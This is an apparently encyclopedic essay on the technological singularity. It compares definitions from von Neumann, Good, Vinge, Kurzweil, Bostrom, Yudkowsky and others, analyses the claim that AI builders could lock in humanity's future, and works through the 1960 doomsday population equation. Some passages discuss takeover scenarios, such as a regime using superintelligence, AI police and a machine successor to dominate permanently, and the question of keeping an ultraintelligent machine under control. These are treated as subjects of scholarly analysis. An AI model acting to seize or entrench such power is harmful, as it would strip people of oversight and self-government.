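# The technological singularity as a boundary, and the claim that its builders could fix humanity's future

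## The two claims and the terms they use

The technological singularity is a supposed boundary in human history that technology would bring about. Writers have used the word for a date at which growth becomes infinite, for a point beyond which present knowledge supports no useful forecasts (a prediction limit), and for a moment after which nobody can redirect events. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman minds would then drive progress and build still better minds in less time, and the human era would end soon afterwards. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this feedback in the 1960s and called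 it an "intelligence explosion".

Besides predicting what will happen, writers often make a claim about who gets to decide it. They say that the people who build the decisive technology could fix how everything afterwards turns out. We call this the fixing claim.

A person can accept either claim without accepting the other. Someone might expect machines to transform the world by 2040 but think that no one will control the result. Someone else might doubt that machine intelligence will improve at a runaway pace but still fear that a government with machines that carry out its orders could permanently prevent its society from changing.

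The fixing claim also assumes that people could stabilise society for millions of years, in many different forms, and that early events determine which. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defends this view and lists several alternatives. Humanity may be almost certain to die out within a million years. Darwinian pressure may push all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection may reliably lead it to some higher goal. In any of these cases the outcome is more or less settled already, so today's builders cannot decide it. Or the choices of intelligent beings may stay unpredictable for ever, in which case nothing the builders decide will last.

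### The basic terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do nearly all intellectual tasks, from payroll to patent disputes, at least as well as humans. Writers set different thresholds. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a system that does every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

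A superintelligence is a mind, usually imagined as a machine, that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess app on a phone can already beat any grandmaster, but it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people in physics, law and military planning too. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters less to the fixing claim than one might expect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their case on machines of roughly human ability and don't think superintelligence is important to it.

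A trajectory is the course of civilisation over thousands of years or more, as opposed to its state at one time. A war or a depression can change that state a great deal and leave the trajectory roughly the same.

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a value or an institution, is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. The side of the road on which a country drives is a familiar, weaker example. Either side was possible early on, but the choice became harder to reverse as cars, junctions and habits adapted to it. Sweden still managed to switch in 1967, and the kind of lock-in discussed here would have to last much longer than a traffic rule. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature as becoming locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability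 afterwards. This definition covers a ruler who could change course at any moment but never will. The philosopher Toby Ord has used a definition based on what is "almost impossible to change", which has trouble with this case because it depends on whose abilities one counts.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent challenges to itself. An ordinary state has similar control inside its own borders, where it collects taxes and lets nobody else raise an army. A singleton extends that control to everyone within reach. Bostrom (2005) introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* to cover arrangements as different as a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, and a self-enforcing moral code that everybody had adopted. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay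 within reach.

### The five premises

Taken apart, the fixing claim needs all of the following:

1. A transition of unusual size occurs.
2. The transition can make some features of the world permanent.
3. A small group is in a position to choose those features.
4. The group can foresee what it is choosing.
5. The choice would not have come out the same anyway.

The size premise is about speed as much as scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In their version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, with Kennedy having 20 minutes to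 decide how to answer Khrushchev. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...* (2025), MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

A change that large need not have permanent effects. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky describes one sense of his phrase in which this century matters because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Billions of years of surprises could still follow. Permanence therefore needs a separate argument, and *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most developed one, which is that machines, unlike people, can copy values without error and never have to die.

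That argument, however, assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the long-lived institution and give it the means to defend itself, which is nearly the opposite of control by a small group. Getting from there to the third premise requires a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, sketches how that might happen. An authoritarian country reaches superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, uses it to dominate the world, guards the regime with AI police and an AI army, and hands over to a machine successor that has the leader's goals. The fixing claim is about the builders, but the person who chooses in this scenario is a head of state, and nothing in it shows that the engineers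 chose anything beyond whom to work for.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, requires only fairly modest foresight from the group. It concerns effects that could easily have failed to occur, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably change the expected value of the future (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability). A group can predict such a change without knowing which future will occur, just as a gambler who knows that a coin is biased can bet well without foreseeing any single toss. Fixing an outcome is harder because the group must know roughly what it will get. Evidence that people can improve the odds of a good future is therefore not enough to establish the fourth premise.

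The last premise is about contingency, the degree to which an outcome depended on particular choices or accidents. If two companies are racing, and each would build the same institution with the same aims, then whatever the winner fixes, the loser would have fixed a few months later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that the future may not be very contingent from where we stand, since most people might come to similar views about what is good after thinking for long enough. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) answers the idea of convergence with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might take care never to learn it. That seems right about dictators, but the case assumes that one person already has all the power, so anyone who uses it to support the premise about contingency also relies on the premise about a small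 group.

Because the claim needs all five premises, mild doubts about each one can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it on the list are true. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### How much would be fixed, and what "could" means

On the strong version of the fixing claim, the builders' decisions settle all later human outcomes. On the weak version, they settle a few important features of the future and leave the rest open. *Beyond Existential Risk* names some candidates for these features: a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space.

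The strong version is very hard to believe of any world that still has people in it. A singleton, as Bostrom points out, could contain an enormous variety of agents with goals of their own, and might do no more than enforce certain background conditions. An institution could also be stable against everything except, say, the results of elections. None of these arrangements would settle who marries whom in the year 40,000. MacAskill's own estimate in *Persistent Path-Dependence* is that the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread between how well and how badly things might turn out, will shrink by about a third this century. The strong version would need it to shrink to nothing, and he is one of the people who think that lasting influence is fairly likely. (His third also counts everything that narrows the range, whether or not a small group chose it.)

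The weak version can still involve very high stakes. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a choice whether to form a strong world government. Forming it would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also lock in a more authoritarian order that makes the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If V is the value of the future without that government, provided humanity survives, then refusing has an expected value of 0.99V and accepting has one of 0.95V, so the permanent 5% loss outweighs the 1% risk of extinction.

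The word "could" may mean either that fixing the future is technically possible or that it is a live prospect. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly defends the possibility. Its most confident claim is that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could simply stagnate. The paper also gives a probability of at least 20% that a society lasting trillions of years is feasible. This estimate covers only whether such a society is possible, not whether anyone will create one.

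Legitimacy is a further question, which neither engineering nor forecasting can settle. A group might have the power to fix some feature of the future, and be likely to use it, without having the right to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish between one person rashly imposing a current best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Whether someone had the right to decide depends mostly on that distinction.

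### Extinction as the simplest case

Human extinction is the plainest example of an event that closes off options. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, defines a persistent state as a subset of the detailed states the world could be in at one moment, such that once the world is in that subset, it is expected to stay there for an extremely long time. Their clearest case is the non-existence of humanity, because the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule.

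Extinction also needs no upkeep, whereas a regime that means to last for a million years has to guard its records, check its machines and watch its rivals. Nor does anyone have to choose extinction. An asteroid could cause it, and so could an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the chance of an asteroid at least ten kilometres across hitting Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives the older example of the glyptodonts, giant armoured relatives of the armadillo. People hunted them, probably without any thought of deciding the long-term future, and they have been gone for 12,000 years.

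In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. On those estimates, human extinction would mostly change who lives here later, and only partly whether anyone does. But the fixing claim is about human outcomes, and for those extinction is final. Extinction is also the only case in which the strong version of the claim is true, because there would be no later human outcomes left to settle.

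So technology can make at least one thing permanent, but this gives very little support to the rest of the fixing claim. A technician who drops a vial might end every human option at once, but that wouldn't show that the technician could have chosen the constitution of the year 5000. Destroying all the options takes far less control and knowledge than selecting one of them.

### A conflict between the two claims

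Vinge's paper contains both claims, and they are in tension. He calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", and says science-fiction writers' most careful extrapolations now run into the unknowable. He also thinks nobody can prevent the singularity. Yet a few pages later he insists that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions so that things go less badly than they might. He compares this to starting an avalanche with a small push.

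If we can't know anything about what lies beyond the boundary, it is hard to see how anyone could choose it. A person who presses one of two unlabelled buttons causes whatever follows, but hasn't chosen it in the sense that deciding the future requires. Vinge saw at least part of this difficulty. He grants that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one, but he doesn't say how the initiators would find out.

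## What writers have meant by "the singularity"

Vinge took the word from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x approaches 0 from above. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, theoretical models place all the mass in a vanishingly small volume and the gravity close by approaches infinity. Some writers on technology have used it to mean that a quantity becomes infinite, others only that the usual rules stop giving sensible answers, and quite a few have meant something else.

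### From von Neumann to Good

The earliest use of "singularity" in connection with technology that Vinge knew of was by the mathematician John von Neumann, and it survives only through his friend Stanisław Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos. After von Neumann died in February 1957, Ulam wrote a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, *Tribute to John von Neumann* (1958). In it he recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

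That is one sentence in an obituary, and it paraphrases a conversation. It doesn't mention thinking machines, a date, or anyone who might steer events. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the first draft, that he had written the article in haste to meet a deadline, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on its exact wording. Still, "essential singularity" is a technical term that both Ulam and von Neumann would have known. In any region around an essential singularity, however small, a function of a complex variable comes as close as you like to every possible value, whereas 1/x just goes to infinity near zero. If von Neumann meant the phrase technically, he was picturing a place where you can no longer tell where the curve is heading by following it, which is closer to a limit on prediction than to runaway growth. But he may have meant only that the change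 would be fundamental.

The feedback process that later writers put at the centre comes from Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. (The paper is older than its date. Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes, traces it to talks he gave in 1962 and 1963.)

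Good didn't use the word "singularity". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an "explosion" also assumes that improvements don't get so much harder to find that they stop.

Good's best-known line is that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything else, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation website organism.earth cuts the sentence off before this condition. The condition is the important part for the claim that the builders could fix humanity's future, because without it they have started a process and have no special say in where it goes.

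### Vinge's definitions

Vinge remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the magazine *Omni*, published in January 1983, which is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for "singularity". In it he wrote that human history will have reached "a kind of singularity" when we create intelligences greater than our own. He compared the transition to the inside of a black hole, and thought that people would no longer be able to understand the world. As evidence, he said that science-fiction writers could no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between had slowed progress.

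On this definition, which doesn't involve infinity or control, the boundary separates a world that people can understand from one that they can't. Another passage of the *Omni* piece, quoted in futurist David Wood's Transpolitica essay *What is the Singularity?*, makes it harder to cite Vinge in support of the claim that the singularity's builders could fix humanity's future. Vinge wrote that the exact means of speeding up the evolution of intelligence is "not important", and that whether people work in silicon or in DNA will have little effect on the ultimate results. Ten years later he was more hopeful about what the initiators could do.

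In his 1993 paper, Vinge made the creation of superhuman intelligence the trigger and named four ways in which it might happen:

1. Someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
3. Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

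The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mostly on the hardware trend. He gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. About four years of that window remain.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress that becomes very fast. For Vinge, superhuman minds were "the essence of the Singularity". Without them, he expected people to have a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He repeated this in the 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites, granting that he and von Neumann shared the idea of an unknowable situation but differed on its cause.

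Vinge also distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which think as people do but much faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which differ in kind, though he admitted that it is hard to say how. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce one human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity had to start from the strong kind. A machine that did a year of ordinary legal work in an afternoon would be weakly superhuman, but it might still leave the world quite easy to understand.

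The paper's definition therefore combines an event (the creation of superhuman minds) with a consequence (the old models stop working). In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge to define the idea more precisely. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Vinge reduced his view to two starting points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this leaves the world afterwards completely unspecified.

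In the email debate that followed, published as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. The complaint is fair about the two points, but Hanson had himself identified the timing as what made Vinge's wider view radical. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they keep improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge thought it would probably take a few decades to build superhuman machines and only a few more years to reach that point.

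Vinge told his commentators that nothing has to become infinite, and agreed that the name's greatest weakness was that it suggests otherwise. He said he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, though it might sound religious. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained the metaphor as drawing on both the mathematical singularity, a place where "some regularity property is lost", and the physical one, a place where the rules change profoundly. He also distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might still argue about, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. His definition covers both, although they are very different situations for anyone hoping to influence the outcome.

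### Kurzweil's definition

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to bring the word to a wide public, and he changed its meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in a passage that Transpolitica quotes, he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". His singularity is a period rather than the single point Vinge described, and it results from the speed of technological change in general. The book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, suggests that he expected humans themselves to live through it. Kurzweil put the date at 2045.

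Kurzweil bases this view on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Sandberg sets out its steps in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). Each stage of biological or technological evolution produces more capable methods that help create the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, and its rate of growth increases. When one method reaches its limit, as shrinking transistors eventually must, another replaces it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, notes that Kurzweil treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely.

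The same chapter explains the name as a reference to a point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. The function here is the rate of progress. This is a reasonable account of where the word comes from, but it fits Kurzweil's own argument badly, because an exponential curve has no singularity. Its value is finite on every date, and if it doubles every two years, it does so in 1990 and in 2090 alike. The shape of the curve therefore can't single out 2045, and Kurzweil chooses that year by comparing computers with brains.

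In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted date and said that the word is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite. He also made the merger of people and machines part of the definition. He expects nanotechnology to eventually connect our brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying our computing power millions of times. He now uses "the singularity" to mean the resulting expansion of intelligence, which he says is so profound that it is hard to comprehend. A world full of superhuman machines and unaltered people would satisfy Vinge's definition but not Kurzweil's.

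The word has an even weaker sense at Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008. According to Transpolitica, the university uses it to mean little more than the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film.

### Attempts to sort out the meanings

Bostrom, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author at different times, used the word for at least three things. He called them verticality (technological development becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (someone creates superhuman AI) and unpredictability (a point beyond which we can predict almost nothing). If superhuman machines transformed the world quickly but in largely foreseeable ways, the first two would have happened without the third. We could then say either that there was no singularity or that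 there was one and Vinge was wrong about it. Bostrom regarded this choice as purely verbal, but worth settling so that people don't talk past each other. Vinge replied that verticality was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, which takes it out of the definition. He continued to defend some form of unpredictability.

A year earlier, Bostrom (1997) had argued in a mailing-list post that if the singularity is by definition the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then it depends on who is predicting. Someone who found a way to make a meaningful forecast about the far future of intelligence would have no singularity ahead of them, even if machines were redesigning themselves. By the time of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he had more or less given up on the word. He writes in the opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, that the book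 is not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of" the singularity.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports, found the mixture of meanings just as annoying. Yudkowsky (2007) divided the field into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

- Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, from which we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
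- The Event Horizon, the school of Vinge. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after that is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a superhuman mind would do you would have to be at least as clever yourself.
- The Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that minds which technology has improved can improve the technology further. The strong claim is that this works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence appears.

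Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends the trend in computer chips to 2099 to predict what the world will be like is predicting the actions of superhuman minds, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its human pace after much faster minds take it over, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. Those two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, since "the machines will go on improving themselves until they hit physical limits" is a fairly detailed forecast of what superhuman minds will do.

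Writers who claim that the singularity's builders could fix humanity's future often draw on all three meanings. A date taken from smooth curves makes the event seem near, the intelligence explosion makes it seem decisive, and the event horizon makes it seem like a complete break with the past. Each of these can be argued for, but the strong versions can't all be true together.

Sandberg went further and listed nine meanings. Besides accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, he included self-improving technology in general, the emergence of superintelligence (with or without an explosion), a phase transition to a new form of organisation, and a "complexity disaster" in which growing interconnection leads to a crisis. His last two meanings are nearly opposite. They are an inflection point, where growth begins to slow down, and infinite progress in a finite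 time, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible.

Sandberg adds two distinctions that cut across the nine meanings: a singularity may be fast or slow, and it may be local or global. It is local if a single entity or small group takes off in capability, and global if the whole economy changes together. The local/global distinction is more relevant to the fixing claim than the rest of the list, because only a local takeoff gives anyone a lead over everyone else. Kurzweil's singularity is global, so it offers no obvious opening for a small group, while Good's could be either local or global.

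In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses of the term. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers adopted a moderate sense, in which an intelligence explosion occurs by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He also separated the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones. Either could happen without the other.

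Chalmers's definition has the advantage of being open to argument. He supposes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Thorstad replies, in the words of a summary by the Global Priorities Institute, that the evidence for this is "local rather than global". It shows that the proportion holds at some points in time, but the argument needs it to hold throughout. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines the singularity more broadly, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. Thorstad's kind of objection does not apply to this definition. The date seems to be part of it, so the same change in 2060 would apparently not count.

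None of these classifications has a separate entry for the point of no return, after which nobody can redirect events, but nearly all the writers mention it in passing. Kurzweil describes an irreversible transformation, Vinge describes a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and Transpolitica expects matters to be "out of human hands" once superintelligence has emerged. Writers usually treat the point of no return as a consequence of great speed or great intelligence and seldom argue for it separately. Yet this sense of "singularity" is the closest to the claim that its builders could fix humanity's future, because it implies that the last chance to influence events comes before the boundary.

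### The senses compared

Few of these authors say how anyone would recognise the boundary, so the fourth column of the table gives the most natural test for each sense. The last column records only whether each definition implies that someone can choose the outcome.

| Sense | Author | What the boundary separates | What would show that the world had crossed it | Does it imply that anyone can choose the outcome? |
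|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of familiar human affairs | Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Human life as we know it from whatever replaces it | Ordinary institutions can no longer carry on | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Chalmers | Machines that people design from machines that better machines design | Each generation of machines designs a better one without human help, and the gains don't fade | No. Good makes control depend on a docile machine |
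| Limit to understanding | Vinge in 1983 | A future that people can make sense of from one that they can't | Informed people can't follow events even after they happen | No, and it makes an informed choice harder |
| Creation of superhuman minds | Vinge in 1993 | A world in which humans are the cleverest beings from one in which they aren't | A mind far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work | No. Vinge adds separately that people can set initial conditions |
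| Irreversible transformation through accelerating change | Kurzweil | Mainly biological people from people merged with machines | Most of people's thinking runs on hardware outside the brain | No. The trend is supposed to continue whoever is in charge |
| Phase transition | Several authors listed by Sandberg | One level of organisation from a higher one | Formerly independent people or systems work as parts of a larger whole | No |
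| Inflection point | An old Extropian FAQ, cited by Yudkowsky | Growth that is speeding up from growth that is slowing down | A lasting slowdown, visible only afterwards | No |
| Infinite progress | Hardly anyone, according to Sandberg | Finite dates from a date at which some quantity is infinite | Nothing could, since nobody can measure an infinite quantity | No |
| Point of no return | No single author | A time when people can redirect events from a time when they can't | Well-resourced attempts to change course keep failing | Not by itself. It implies only that any choice must come earlier |

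The entries in the last column are much the same because the definitions describe an event or a condition, not whether anyone can cause it on purpose or control it. Writers who think someone will be in control have to add that claim separately, as Good does with docility and Vinge does with his initiators. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character looks forward to the day "when we control the Singularity", as people have learned to control fire and lightning. He is expressing a hope about the event that the word itself doesn't support.

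Several of the tests are also so loose that people could disagree about whether the world has already passed them. When Vinge spoke at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member said he thought one version, in which people and their tools together make up a superhuman organism, had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan made a similar case at length in the 1998 debate (Finney and colleagues). He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so companies are already superintelligences of a kind, produced by language, money, writing and law. If that counts as a singularity, then humanity has been through one without any small group fixing the result, which is at least a mild problem for anyone who infers the fixing claim from the word alone.

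### Use of the word since 2025

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew new attention to the word in June 2025 with an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing that crosses it can return. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it. Altman seems to mean that the world has passed a point of no return and that daily life so far feels surprisingly ordinary.

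Altman uses "event horizon" to mean a point of no return, whereas Yudkowsky's "event horizon" school used it to mean a limit on prediction. Altman is willing to say what lies beyond his. He expected 2026 to bring systems that can work out novel insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, which is close to Kurzweil's view, and calls the help that AI gives to AI researchers a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, which is an early stage of the mechanism Good described. In Vinge's terms, the whole picture is a soft takeoff.

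Altman also writes as though much remains to be decided. He wants companies to work out how to make AI systems do what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. He wants society to decide the broad limits on how people use it. If all that is still open, then "past the event horizon" can only mean that nobody will stop the technology from coming, not that nobody can influence what it does.

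Governments have lately preferred to talk about superintelligence, usually written as two words. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The phrase refers here to a kind of machine and the firms that build it. Such measures don't presuppose a date when growth becomes infinite or forecasts stop working, and they make sense only if people can still affect what happens.

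Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) in The Express Tribune.

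## The singularity as growth that becomes infinite at a date

Hardly anyone expects progress to become literally infinite, but this is the only meaning of "singularity" that people can write as an equation and check against data. The same equation is relevant to Good's intelligence explosion because it shows when self-improving machines would speed up and when they would slow down.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

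Suppose a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size. In symbols, dx/dt = kx, where dx/dt is the amount x gains per year and k is a constant. If k is 0.02, then x grows by about 2% a year whether it is large or small. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting size and t is the number of years. You can put any date you like into that formula and a finite number comes out. (For distant dates it may be a ridiculous number, but it's still finite.)

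Growth is hyperbolic if the percentage growth rate is proportional to size, so that something twice as big grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Then dx/dt = kx². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator starts at 1 and shrinks steadily to zero at t = 1/(kx₀), when x becomes infinite.

Take kx₀ = 0.02 a year, so that growth again starts at 2%. The divergence then comes after 1/0.02 = 50 years. Starting both curves at 1:

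| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 2.7 | 500 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 60 | 3.3 | −5 |

After ten years the curves are still hard to tell apart. The hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take exactly 50 years in total. Past that date, as the last row shows, the formula gives a negative size, which is meaningless for a population or an economy.

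If dx/dt = kx^φ, then x diverges at some date for any exponent φ above 1, not just 2, and never does otherwise. The date is very sensitive to φ. Starting from the same 2% growth rate, x diverges after 500 years if the exponent is 1.1, compared with 50 years if it is 2.

Kurzweil's exponential curves therefore never diverge, and neither do the double exponentials he sometimes uses, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Sandberg points out that Kurzweil assumes the resources going into computing grow on a fixed exponential schedule, regardless of how knowledge grows. If growing knowledge attracted even some of those resources, as Kurzweil's own account of technology suggests it would, his equations would diverge at a finite date. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil tentatively rejected growth that fast, partly because infinite information seemed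 so unlikely to him. That is a sensible reason to distrust an equation near its divergence, but it doesn't show which equation fits the earlier years.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was about world population. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of the population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them.

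Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people are different, because they can talk to one another and form coalitions against nature. More people would then mean better technology and faster growth. The best fit made growth proportional to almost exactly the square of the population, and the solution was

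N = 179 billion / τ^0.99,

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The typical error over two thousand years was about 7%. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, using the data of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

A year before the date, in November 2025, τ is 1, so the formula gives 179 billion people and a growth rate of 99% a year. The population would double in about six months. People can't reproduce that fast. Even if every woman and girl had a baby every nine months and nobody died, the population would grow by only about half every nine months. The curve was already climbing faster than that by the second half of 2024. On 7 October 2026, with 37 days to go, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people.

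The actual world population is about 8.3 billion, according to a United Nations projection for July 2026 reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), with growth of 0.83% this year. In *World Population Day* (2026), the Census Bureau puts it at 8.2 billion for the same month and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

For a long time, however, the forecast looked good. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. It fell behind in about 1993 according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), and in about 2000 according to *End of the world in 2026?*, while Sandberg says that population has not fitted the curve since 1970.

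The growth rate partly explains why these dates differ. It peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025), while the formula gives only about 1.6% for that year. After that the real rate fell and the formula's rate kept rising, but the population's lead over the formula took decades to disappear. The feedback that was supposed to drive the curve had therefore stopped working some thirty years before the total clearly dropped below it, and in 1990 the total alone still seemed to support the theory.

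The predicted date had a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years, which covers the scatter of the data if the equation is right, but not the possibility that the equation stops applying. The data also constrain the date less tightly than that figure suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve diverging around 2100, with a somewhat different exponent, also fits them reasonably well.

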